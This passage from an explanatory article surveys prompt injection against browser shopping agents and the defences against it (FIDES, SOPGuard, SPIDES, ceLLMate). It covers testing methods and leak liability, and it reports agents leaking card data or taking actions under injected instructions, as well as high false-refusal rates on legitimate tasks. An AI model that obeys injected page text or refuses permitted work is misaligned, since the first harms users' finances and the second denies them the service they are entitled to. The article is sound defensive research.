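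The 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 applies only with auto mode on. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is more hopeful than 129 scenarios can support. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, seeing no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.8% of scenarios. A company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 also can't assume it will get the same result, because the safeguards belong to Anthropic's products.

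Injection rates also leave out leaks that need no injection, such as an agent paying a fake shop. OpenAI tested Astra on workplace tasks that had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but could all be completed safely. Under the default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Astra exposed data it shouldn't have in 4.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was 4.3% without the policy, so the policy made no clear difference.

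Neither company publishes a false-refusal rate alongside these injection results. Buyers should ask for one, measured with the same safeguards on. They should also ask how many scenarios had at least one successful attack, and after how many attempts.

Like the leak rates on fraudulent sites, these figures don't measure the chance that a particular user's card number will leak. A finance team choosing between two agents can reasonably prefer the one with the lower rate in the same test, but it should set the agent's access and spending limits assuming that an attack will eventually succeed.

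## Enforcing rules on where data may be sent

If some attack will eventually steer the model, software outside the model has to control which of the model's actions go ahead. Whether an action should be allowed depends on which site the data came from, who may read it, and whether untrusted text could have influenced the action. Information-flow control records these facts as labels on the data, and ordinary code checks the labels before each action.

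### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. The first plans the task from the user's request and never receives text written by strangers, while the second reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the second model's results in variables, which the first model refers to by name without receiving their contents.

For the kettle errand, the planner's steps might be to open three product pages, have the reader extract the price from each, and show the user the lowest. If a review contains an instruction to send out the card number, only the reader processes it, and the reader can't send anything. The attacker can still make the reader return a false price, so the software also needs rules about what the agent may do with a value from an untrusted page.

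CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) adds such rules. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, CaMeL's planner writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan, makes the tool calls, and labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Before each call, a policy function receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". An email policy could therefore deny a message containing the user's bank balance unless the recipient is permitted to read the balance.

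*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox, which allows or blocks a whole capability. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a message that looks normal. CaMeL can allow one email and block another based on the data they contain. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where a program will send data, and recommends a simpler language built for the purpose.

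### Letting the planner read, at a price

A planner that sees no page text can't do a task whose next step depends on what a page contains, such as "pay any bill in my inbox that is due this week". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner open a variable but then restricts what the agent can do.

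FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is a set of permitted readers. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only those who may read every part may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read the sales figures, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read the payroll, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

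The planner's context has labels too, and they tighten each time it opens a variable with stricter ones. FIDES applies two rules to the agent's actions:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the context and arguments behind it are trusted.
- The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is a permitted reader of the data.

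The planner can also send the reader model a question with a limited set of answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so an attacker can make it wrong but can't fit an instruction or a web address into it. A policy may therefore let the planner act on the answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without its limited answers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. In the banking tests, 48 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o without the rules, and none succeeded with them. But the rules also cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 98.8% to 37.5%. The variables in FIDES raised that share to 52.5% with the rules still in place, and no attack succeeded.

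A stronger model made better use of the variables. Across all four kinds of task, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent under the same rules was 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with OpenAI's o1. Newer models may do better still, but some failures don't come from the model. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. The same problem affects an agent that pays invoices, because the amount and the payee's account number come from a document someone else wrote. A person has to approve those payments, or they have to match a trusted record.

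FIDES's guarantee also covers only data that the agent sends directly. If the agent visits a shop only when the balance is above £60, the shop can infer this from the visit, even though no message contains the balance. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require blocking almost every outside action once the agent had read anything confidential.

### Following data by its origin

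CaMeL and FIDES assume that each tool has one known effect and that its results come with enough information to label them. Neither assumption holds for a browser agent. Zverev and colleagues point out that a click may follow a link or delete an account, and that a web page normally has no label except its origin.

SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, works with that one label. It would handle the leak of the bank balance to the kettle shop like this:

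1. The agent reads the bank page. SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the label (https, bank.example, 443).
2. The agent works out that £212 is available. SOPGuard has the model identify which stored items this result came from, and gives it their labels.
3. The agent tries to type the £212 into the shop's order form. SOPGuard looks up the label and compares it with the shop's origin.
4. The two differ, so SOPGuard pauses the action and shows a pop-up naming both origins. The agent types the balance only if the user approves.

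Text that combines data from several sites carries all their labels, and SOPGuard asks the user if any of them differs from the sink.

With SOPGuard, BrowserOS had no violations in SOPBench, either in the attacks or in the case without an attacker where the agent had copied private data from a frame. Average running time rose by between 2.07% and 5.79%. SOPGuard made no statistically significant difference to task scores on the general browsing benchmarks.

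SOPGuard works without detecting attacks, which is useful because these attacks proved hard to detect. Wang and colleagues also tested five injection detectors on the hostile pages, and each missed many hostile pages or flagged many clean ones. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of hostile pages but flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of hostile pages.

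The weak point is the second step, where a language model decides which labels carry over. SOPGuard could avoid relying on the model by giving every new piece of text the labels of all the sites in the history, but it would then interrupt the user constantly. Once the agent had read the bank page, even a reply based only on a shop's text would trigger a pop-up.

Wang and colleagues measured the model's accuracy as the overlap between the origins it named and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 with data from up to ten sites, and GPT-5.4-mini scored lower. The researchers also wrote attacks meant to make the model attribute the private data to the attacker's own page, so that the labels would match. Hand-written attacks barely raised the violation rate, and attacks that software had refined over many attempts raised it slightly. The zero-violation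 result therefore applies only to attackers who don't target the labelling.

An auditor should also check which actions trigger the comparison. Wang and colleagues describe it for tools that write text into a page. An agent can also send data by opening a web address that contains it, so opening an address should trigger the comparison too.

### A leak that stays on one site

Origins don't separate the private and public parts of the same site. Zverev and colleagues showed this on an imitation social network, using a direct message that contained an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Both pages had the same origin, so SOPGuard never asked the user, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs.

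Labelling data by origin can also trigger unnecessary approval requests. In another task, the user wanted to check whether a discount on a speaker was genuine by looking up its normal price on another site. The agent had to send the product's name to that site, and SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. A product name isn't secret, but SOPGuard's labels don't record who may read it.

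### Labels for each part of a page

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, applies FIDES's approach to browsers by giving each page element a label (*I*, *R*). *I* is the element's integrity, either trusted or untrusted. *R* is the set of permitted readers, which can include the user and any web origins. If *R* includes the user and every origin, the element is public.

The user keeps a list of trusted sites, and the operators of those sites write the labels into their pages. A shop would mark customer reviews as untrusted, because it can't vouch for them, and would restrict who can read a customer's payment details. SPIDES treats everything on an unlisted site as untrusted and public.

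The context has its own label, (*I*<sub>ctx</sub>, *R*<sub>ctx</sub>), which starts as trusted and public. When the agent loads a page, SPIDES replaces an element with a placeholder such as "[var_3]" if either condition holds:

- *I*<sub>ctx</sub> is trusted and *I* is untrusted.
- *R*<sub>ctx</sub> ⊄ *R*, meaning that some permitted reader of the context isn't a permitted reader of the element.

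The agent can pass a placeholder to a separate model that has no tools, or enter it in a form without seeing what it stands for. It can also ask to reveal the contents. SPIDES then combines the element's label with the context's, so the context becomes untrusted if the element was, and the context's set of readers shrinks to *R*<sub>ctx</sub> ∩ *R*. The context's label never loosens during the task.

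### The saved card and the hostile review

The paper's example is a page on shop.com that sells earbuds for £79. The page also shows the last four digits of the user's saved card and a customer review containing an injected instruction. The table shows what the agent can see as it reveals more of the page.

| Element | Label | At the start | After revealing the card | After also revealing the review |
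|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and price | Trusted, public | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Saved card | Trusted, {user, shop.com} | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Customer review | Untrusted, public | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| Context label | | Trusted, public | Trusted, {user, shop.com} | Untrusted, {user, shop.com} |

SPIDES hides the card at the start because the context is public and the card isn't. Once the card is revealed, only the user and shop.com may read the context. The review stays hidden because the context is still trusted.

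Two conditions then determine what the agent may do. The trusted-action condition, *P*<sub>T</sub>, holds if the context and everything in the proposed action are trusted. The permitted-flow condition, *P*<sub>F</sub>, holds if the target site is a permitted reader of both the context and any variables in the action. The rule depends on the kind of action:

| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reading a page | None |
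| Typing or selecting without submitting, on any site | *P*<sub>T</sub> or *P*<sub>F</sub> |
| Clicking, submitting or opening a page on an unlisted site | *P*<sub>T</sub> or *P*<sub>F</sub> |
| Clicking, submitting or opening a page on a listed site | *P*<sub>T</sub> |
| Running code in the page | Always blocked |

If an action doesn't meet its requirement, SPIDES asks the user to approve it. The rule is stricter for listed sites because the user may have an account there, and a click could spend money or change a setting.

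Suppose the agent has revealed both the card and the review, and the injected instruction makes it try to type the card details into a form on another site. *P*<sub>T</sub> fails because the context is untrusted, and *P*<sub>F</sub> fails because the other site isn't in {user, shop.com}, so SPIDES stops the action and asks the user. The agent can still type the details into a form on shop.com, which is a permitted reader, but needs approval to place the order there.

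The same rule would catch the attack in which an agent spells out a card number by choosing which links to click. The agent has to reveal the attacker's page to follow the instructions on it, which makes the context untrusted. If the context also contains the card number, the attacker's site isn't permitted to read it, so even a click on an ordinary-looking link there needs approval.

Before the agent reveals the review, however, SPIDES would let it type the card details into a form on another site. This kind of action needs only one condition to hold, and *P*<sub>T</sub> does. Zverev and colleagues allow this because no attacker's text could have influenced the decision. This rule keeps requests to a minimum but does not catch the model's own mistakes.

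For example, the agent might summarise a page that has a private frame from another site and post the summary on the outer page. SPIDES's rules would allow this if both sites are on the user's list and have marked their text as trusted, whereas SOPGuard would prompt the user. To prevent such accidents, a developer could always require *P*<sub>F</sub> for card numbers and account data, but this would lead to more requests.

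### A test with 56 attacks

Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine, and labelled every page themselves. They put 16 of the sites on the user's trusted list. They wrote 56 legitimate tasks, 22 of which need data to move between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks were designed to leak private data and half to make the agent take an unauthorised action. The attacker's text appeared on the attacker's own site in 11 attacks, in users' posts on trusted sites in 29, and in embedded frames in 16.

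The test assumes an attacker more powerful than any real one. In 50 of the attacks, once the attacker's instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's choice with a fixed series of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. The result therefore doesn't depend on the model's resistance to injection. In the other six attacks, which planted false data for the agent to rely on, the researchers let the model respond normally.

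They compared SPIDES with SOPGuard and with UCM, a defence by Nikolić and colleagues that hides untrusted text from the main model but doesn't track private data. UCM's reader model can return only limited answers, such as a number or a choice from a list. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of legitimate tasks completed. Some totals are calculated from the paper's separate results for each kind of attack and task.

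| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | UCM | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% / 91.1% | 57.9% / 93.2% | 6.4% / 67.5% | 0% / 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% / 88.2% | 58.2% / 85.7% | 6.8% / 42.9% | 0% / 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% / 58.2% | 53.2% / 58.2% | 5.4% / 48.9% | 0% / 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% / 68.9% | 65.7% / 66.1% | 4.6% / 58.2% | 0% / 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5% / 88.9% | 73.2% / 90.0% | 6.1% / 56.1% | 0% / 82.1% |

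No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard and 4.6% to 6.8% against UCM. The comparison disadvantages SOPGuard, which was designed to stop data moving between sites, not unauthorised purchases or leaks within one site. UCM blocked all 50 attacks that used instructions, but 43% to 63% of attempts at attacks that used false data succeeded. Those percentages are rough because there were only six such attacks.

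SPIDES's 0% result follows partly from its rules, so it is more a check that the software applied them correctly than a measurement of an unknown risk. It also depends on the researchers' assumption that the user approves every legitimate request and denies every request that an attacker has influenced. If a real user approved an attacker-influenced request, the attack could succeed.

SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the legitimate tasks. Its largest drop compared with the same agent with no defence was 11 percentage points, with GPT-5.6 Terra. It completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent with one of the two Claude Opus models and clearly more with the other. Anthropic's safety classifiers had blocked some responses when the agent read attachments containing passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding that content from the main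 model. This benefit may disappear if Anthropic changes its classifiers.

The hiding also costs money, because the agent makes extra calls to query the reader model and reveal variables. Zverev and colleagues estimate that running the models costs $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. The estimate excludes discounts for repeated input, so actual costs may be lower.

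### How many approvals a task needs

With its normal settings, SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, which asks less often because it lets more data through.

To compare the defences fairly, Zverev and colleagues followed the approach of *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) and made each one ask for approval wherever it would otherwise protect less well than SPIDES. They then counted the tasks each defence completed within a given number of approvals. With up to eight approvals allowed, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard and UCM on every model, and it generally led at lower limits too. Labelling parts of a page therefore interrupts the user less often for the same level of protection.

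Most of the remaining approval requests occur because labels can only become more restrictive. On the kettle errand, the agent has to compare prices and reviews from shops that aren't on the user's list. Once it reveals them, the context is untrusted until the task ends, and every later click on a listed site needs approval, even a harmless one such as opening the inbox to file the confirmation email.

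The order of the steps also matters. If the agent reads the bank balance into its context before it reads the reviews, it may send data from that context only to the user and the bank. It then can't type "kettle" into a shop's search box without approval. Checking the balance in a separate session would avoid this. The approval at checkout adds little work for the user, since a shopping agent should ask for approval before a payment anyway.

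### Checking what a request does

ceLLMate takes a different approach and ignores where the data came from. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser eventually sends a request to a website, and Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, argue that the request is easier to interpret than the click. A click is just a position on the screen, but a particular request to Amazon's checkout address always means "place an order".

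Each website publishes a list of its important requests and what they do, along with policies for them. Before the agent opens any page, a language model reads the user's instruction and selects the policies the task needs. Once the user confirms the selection, a browser extension checks every request against it. For example, one policy permits an Amazon order of up to $50. The extension can also count orders, to stop an agent with a $50 limit from placing two orders of $49 each.

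To test ceLLMate, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab. The user's task required only reading and writing comments, but the scripts tried to steal access tokens, delete projects and add the attacker as a collaborator. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Pages took 7.25% to 15% longer to load, depending on how many requests the site had listed. The researchers chose attacks that the policy explicitly ruled out, so the test doesn't show whether ceLLMate can stop misuse of permitted actions.

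That is the main difference from SPIDES. If the task allows the agent to post comments, ceLLMate doesn't stop it from posting a card number in one. SPIDES has no spending limit and can't distinguish a £54 order from a £540 one. The two check different things, so they could be used together. ceLLMate doesn't depend on how the agent reads a page, so it could also protect agents that use screenshots.

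In shopping tasks that included a value such as a spending limit, the three models tested chose the right policies and values in 81% to 97% of cases. These figures are approximate because there were only 32 such tasks. Still, a wrong limit is plausible enough that the user should read the confirmation.

ceLLMate is also awkward for comparison shopping. It requires the user to name the sites the agent may visit, so it accepts "buy a coffee maker on Amazon" but rejects "buy a coffee maker". If the user names a site that turns out to be hostile, ceLLMate allows it. It still prevents the site from making the agent act in the user's email or bank account, because it blocks sites that the task doesn't need. But unless a suitable policy is in place, the hostile site can receive whatever is in the agent's context.

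### What websites and users have to supply

The researchers labelled all the pages in SPIDES's test. On the real web, each site's operator would have to label its pages and keep the labels accurate as the pages change. Zverev and colleagues argue that this work is similar to adding the accessibility information many sites already provide. The comparison is reasonable for the amount of work, but a missing privacy label could go unnoticed until data leaks, whereas people who use screen readers may notice a missing accessibility label.

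By default, SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a listed site as trusted and public, which makes missing labels more dangerous. If a user lists a shop that hasn't labelled its reviews, SPIDES shows the agent a hostile review as though the shop had written it. If the user lists a bank that has no labels, the user's balance counts as public and the agent may send it anywhere. Leaving the bank off the list doesn't help, because SPIDES treats everything on an unlisted site as public too.

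A browser maker could choose the opposite default and treat everything on a listed site as untrusted and private until the operator labels it. That would protect the balance but trigger many more requests. Until banks and shops add labels, SPIDES may be most practical in a company's own accounting system, where the same organisation controls the pages and the agent.

A dishonest site on the trusted list can mark its own text as trusted, and the agent will then act on it without asking. Zverev and colleagues suggest starting the list from public databases of site reputations, so an error in a database would become an error in the agent's rules. An attacker who inserts code into a trusted site could also change the labels, and SPIDES relies on the site's existing defences to prevent that.

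SPIDES also works only with agents that read a page as text. A screenshot would show the model the saved card and the hostile review, even if the text version used placeholders. A buyer should check that the agent doesn't take screenshots, even when the text version of a page is incomplete.

SPIDES also defines permitted readers as whole sites, which is too coarse for shared documents. Suppose a finance team keeps a confidential workbook and a workbook shared with suppliers on the same website. Because the site may read the confidential figures, SPIDES would let the agent type them into the shared workbook, even after the agent had read a hostile instruction. On the social network, SPIDES blocked a similar attack in all 25 runs because the agent had to click "Save changes", which SPIDES allows only in a trusted context. A spreadsheet that saves each cell automatically doesn't require that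 click. The owner could reduce the risk by putting the two workbooks on different sites or giving the agent access to only one.

### A fraudulent merchant with the right permission

Labels can help with fake copies of a known service. If only the bank's website is permitted to read the user's banking password, a fake bank page is not a permitted reader. The agent normally has to reveal the fake page's text to use it, which makes the context untrusted, so SPIDES asks the user before the agent types the password. The user still has to notice that the address is wrong, but the agent no longer decides alone whether to enter the password.

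SPIDES may not stop a fake shop that operates under its own name. Suppose the cheapest kettle is on a site that the user has never visited and that takes payment without sending the goods. The site isn't a permitted reader of the card number, so SPIDES asks the user whether the agent may send it there. The user wants the kettle and approves. SPIDES has worked as designed, because the user agreed to that recipient.

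Buying from an honest small shop would produce the same request with the same labels. *I* records whether someone the user trusts vouches for a piece of text, and *R* records who may read it. Neither label shows whether the merchant will deliver a kettle. SOPGuard has the same limitation because it compares origins, and a fraudulent shop has a valid origin of its own. ceLLMate can cap the price but would permit the order if the user had named the shop.

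Telling the two shops apart requires evidence from outside the page, such as the company's registration or complaints from earlier customers. If that evidence is missing or wrong, a restricted payment token can still limit the loss.

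## Testing an agent before release and responding to a leak

Access limits, approval requests and data labels protect users only if they work in the finished product, with its own model, browser and settings. A developer can check this by sending the agent to websites built for the test and recording what reaches their servers. An agent that leaks nothing in testing could still leak data after release, so the developer also needs a plan for responding to a leak, and users need to know who would bear the loss.

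### Setting up the test

A developer can run the test in this order:

1. Plant invented card and account data wherever the agent could find real data.
2. Build hostile websites, and give each one a legitimate twin.
3. Record every request that reaches the websites' servers.
4. Run each case several times.
5. Have an attacker study the results, rewrite the hostile pages and try again.

The planted data should have a different value in each place. If the balance on the imitation bank page differs from the one in the agent's memory, the tester can tell which of them leaked. Ahmed and colleagues gave every planted value in CredLeakBench an explicit prefix, which makes the values easy to find in a log. But a model might identify such values as fake, so some runs should use realistic ones.

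A hostile site and its harmless twin should differ only in the feature under test. If the hostile shops also looked cruder, the agent could pass by judging their design. The sites also have to work, because testers could mistake a broken payment button for a successful defence. While building ScamWorld, Wu and colleagues ran an agent through every task to find broken links and missing pages, and used scripts to check that each site recorded the outcome correctly.

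Testers should take evidence of a leak from the server, not from the agent's own account. Ahmed and colleagues used a network log that software could add to but not alter. A search for exact values alone would miss a card number that the agent had encoded or split between requests, so testers should keep the complete requests and search for these forms too. The log must also cover images, link previews and the other outbound channels.

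Both groups hosted their sites locally, which keeps the test away from real services. But if a product fetches pages or previews through the vendor's servers, those servers can't reach a site on the tester's own computer, so the test site must be hosted on the public internet.

A hostile run without a leak isn't always a success. In ScamWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna took the harmful action in 11% of episodes and warned the user in 79%. In the other 10% it did neither, which can mean it stopped for another reason, asked for more information or ran out of steps. Testers should count these runs separately, because a more capable version of the agent might get further and leak the data.

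Legitimate runs also need a strict definition of success. CredLeakBench counts any form submission as completing the task, but a shopping agent should pass only if it orders the right product at the right price and sends it to the right address.

Repeating a case shows how consistently the agent behaves on one page. Ahmed and colleagues ran each case three times, and the closed models' overall leak rates had standard deviations of at most 1.8 percentage points. More repeats would have added little, but testing new pages could have revealed new weaknesses.

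The attacker in the last step should have a copy of the agent, a description of its defences and a fixed amount of time. After the attacker picks their best pages, the tester should rerun them in fresh sessions, because the best of many attempts may have worked by luck. The developer should also test the software controls with scripts that act like a hijacked agent, as Zverev and colleagues did for SPIDES.

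### Why a leak rate alone misleads

An agent can achieve a low leak rate by doing very little. Balanced accuracy combines the leak rate with the false-refusal rate:

balanced accuracy = [(1 − leak rate) + (1 − false-refusal rate)] / 2

When users asked Claude Opus 4.8 to sign in to a service, it leaked data in 31.2% of phishing runs and wrongly refused 6.6% of legitimate tasks, so its balanced accuracy was (68.8% + 93.4%) / 2 = 81.1%. When they asked it to sort an inbox, it leaked data in only 1.8% of phishing runs but failed 88.3% of legitimate tasks, for a balanced accuracy of about 55%.

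An agent that refuses everything scores 50%, and so does one that submits data to every site. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 50% in the inbox test when the user's wording was cautious, with no leaks and a false-refusal rate of 100%.

The two Opus results come from different tasks, so they don't show the effect of a defence. The table compares results for GPT-5-mini on one task, signing in at a link the user supplied. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the published rates.

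| Condition | Leak rate | False-refusal rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording from the user | 59.9% | 0.0% | 70% |
| Cautious wording from the user | 9.4% | 46.9% | 72% |
| No security guidance | 71.9% | 25.0% | 52% |
| Official domain supplied | 22.4% | 1.6% | 88% |

Cautious wording barely changed the agent's balanced accuracy in telling the sites apart, but supplying the official domain raised it by 36 points.

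Balanced accuracy gives leaks and false refusals equal weight, though few users would consider them equally bad. GPT-5-mini had the highest balanced accuracy in the inbox test, 71.1%, even though it leaked data in 14.1% of phishing runs. Someone whose agent holds a banking password might prefer Opus 4.8, which had a lower leak rate but many refusals. A developer should therefore set separate limits for the leak rate and the false refusal rate, and use balanced accuracy only as a summary.

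### What zero leaks prove

Suppose an agent leaks data with probability *p* each time it meets a hostile site. The chance that it completes *n* independent runs without a leak is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs. (The 2.8% given earlier for Opus 5's 129 scenarios comes from a two-sided interval, whose upper end is about 3.7/*n*.)

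The developer can estimate the number of leaks by multiplying the number of tasks, the share that lead to a hostile site and the leak rate. For example, if users give the agent 100,000 tasks and one in 1,000 leads to a hostile site, there would be 100 encounters, and a leak rate of 1% would produce one leak on average. If one task in 100 led to a hostile site, the average would be ten leaks. Both encounter rates are invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real one for its own users.

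The bound also requires independent runs, and repeated visits to one page are not independent. If a tester runs the agent 30 times on each of ten hostile sites, the 300 runs may provide little more information than one run per site. With ten independent results, the upper bound is about 26%. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole websites instead of individual episodes. For the 3/*n* bound to hold, the tester should use a different site for each run and draw the sites at random from the kinds the agent will visit.

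Tests on random pages can underestimate the risk from an attacker who adapts, because the attacker doesn't choose pages at random. Suppose the agent leaks data on only one in 1,000 page designs. A test of 300 random designs would have a 74% chance of finding no leak. But an attacker who discovers a design that works can use it on every page they publish, and nearly every visit will cause a leak.

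It is therefore better to report the result of an adaptive test along with the effort behind it, for example "two testers who knew the defences found no leaks in 40 hours of work". This result can't be converted into a probability of a leak.

### Deciding whether to release the kettle agent

Suppose the developer has followed the earlier advice. The kettle agent shops in a separate browser profile with no bank or email login, and receives only a "yes" or "no" about the balance. Other software fills in the card details after the user approves the recipient and price. The table lists some paired tests for this agent.

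| Hostile case | Legitimate twin | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|
| A review with an instruction to send out the card number | The same page with an ordinary review | Card data in any request |
| A copy of a known shop at the wrong address | The shop at its official address | Card data or a password at the false address |
| An order form that requires the buyer's bank balance | The same form without that field | The balance, or an attempt to open the bank's site |
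| A product page whose links can spell out private data | The same catalogue with ordinary links | A sequence of visits that matches a planted value |
| A checkout that adds a fee after approval | A checkout at the approved price | A payment that differs from the approval |

A fake shop that uses its own name instead of impersonating a real shop needs a separate test. If the user approved the payment, the tester should record the lost money but not count it as a leak.

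Any one of these findings should block release:

- The full card number or the bank balance appears in the shopping agent's context, even if it doesn't leak.
- A script acting as a hijacked agent sends protected data to an unauthorised recipient or makes a payment the user didn't approve.
- Protected data reaches a hostile server during an ordinary or adaptive run.
- The false-refusal rate exceeds the limit the developer set before testing.
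- The expected number of leaks, calculated from the upper bound, exceeds what the developer has decided it can accept.
- The developer can't stop a session, revoke its payment tokens or reconstruct its actions from the logs.

For example, suppose the agent leaks nothing on 300 different hostile sites and fails 12 of 300 legitimate purchases. Its false-refusal rate is 4% and its balanced accuracy is 98%. If one saved snapshot contains the full card number, the developer should still delay the release, because a new attack could make the agent send that number. After fixing the fault, the developer should repeat the test with some new sites, because the fix may work only on the pages that exposed the problem.

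A new model, system prompt or browser version can change the results, so the agent needs another test after each change. Developers' published injection rates don't replace a test of the whole product.

### Responding to a leak

If the agent has sent card details to a fake shop, the user or the company operating the agent should take these steps:

1. Stop the session and any scripts the agent started, and disconnect the agent from other accounts.
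2. Revoke its payment tokens and any standing permission to buy.
3. Ask the bank to block and replace the card, and dispute any payments the user doesn't recognise.
4. Sign out of every session on the affected accounts and change their passwords, using a browser the agent can't access.
5. Save the agent's snapshots, actions, outgoing requests, memory and browsing history.
6. Find out what else was in the context and which accounts the agent could open.

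Whoever discovers the leak should block the card without waiting for an investigation. They should also save the logs before anyone clears the agent's memory or uninstalls the browser, because the logs may be the only evidence linking the theft to a web page. If a second person is available, they can save the logs while the first deals with the bank.

The card number may be only part of the loss. If the agent had also read a bank statement or opened the inbox, the investigator should search its outgoing requests for that data. If the logs are incomplete, it's safer to assume that everything in the agent's context has leaked. The investigator should also look for changes the agent made, such as a new delivery address, recovery email or mail-forwarding rule. A company has to identify any customers or suppliers whose data was exposed and check whether it must notify them or a regulator.

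In the United States, delay can cost the user money. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains the limits for unauthorised transfers made with a lost or stolen debit card or access code:

| When the consumer tells the bank | The most they can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
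| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the first unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for earlier transfers, and no limit on later ones until they tell the bank |

A phone call counts as notice. To hold the consumer liable for more than $50, the bank must show that earlier notice would have prevented the additional transfers. Card networks' rules often reduce the consumer's liability to zero.

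Before the agent goes back into use, its developer should turn the attack into a new test case and add variations of it.

### When a thief uses the data

US law treats a payment made by a thief with stolen details differently from one the agent makes itself. Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without authority and the consumer gets no benefit.

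The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* state that a consumer who is tricked into revealing account details hasn't authorized the thief to transfer money. The bank also can't increase the consumer's liability for being careless.

This guidance mostly dates from 2021 and doesn't mention AI agents, so it's unclear what happens when a fake shop tricks the agent instead of the user. The user probably keeps the same protection, because the guidance also treats a transfer as unauthorised when a hacker steals the details from a company the consumer had shared them with. Tricking an agent into giving up the user's details is similar, but a bank could dispute the comparison.

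Credit cards fall under Regulation Z. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* cap the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. If someone without authority orders goods online using only the card number and other details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing.

### When the agent makes the payment

The user has a weaker case if the agent itself overspends. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. Regulation Z has a similar rule for credit cards.

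The rules give a family member and a co-worker as examples, and lawyers and banks disagree about how clearly the rules apply to software. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from a law firm, calls the question between users and banks "largely settled" and says that a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible for what follows. The CBA, a trade association for US consumer banks, says the existing rules have "an uncertain application" to payments by AI agents.

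Goodwin's reading fits an agent that buys the wrong kettle by mistake. It is less convincing when an attacker's text makes the agent pay for something the user never requested. Regulation E's comment on fraud covers a person who obtained the card or access code through fraud, but an attacker who steers the agent may never obtain either. Regulation Z's comment also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which seems to describe this attack. A credit card may therefore give the user a stronger claim, though a court or regulator would have to decide whether that wording covers an injected instruction.

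A credit card can also help if a fake shop takes an approved payment and sends nothing. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, Mondaq's reprint of a Goodwin alert, explains that consumers can dispute a credit card purchase that doesn't arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant bears the loss, not the bank.

Companies have less protection than consumers because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. For commercial payment orders, Goodwin says state law generally makes even an unauthorised payment binding on the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A company with at least ten employee credit cards can also agree with the issuer to accept liability above the usual $50 limit. A finance team should check its bank and card agreements before it lets an agent pay bills.

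The user may instead try to recover the money from the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers this the least settled dispute, because current law doesn't specify who should pay when an agent exceeds its instructions. Visa requires providers to verify what the user asked for, enforce the user's limits and keep records, but a customer can still sue a provider that follows these rules. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that one New York enforcement attorney thinks AI providers should bear these losses, though that opinion isn't binding.

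### The position in Europe

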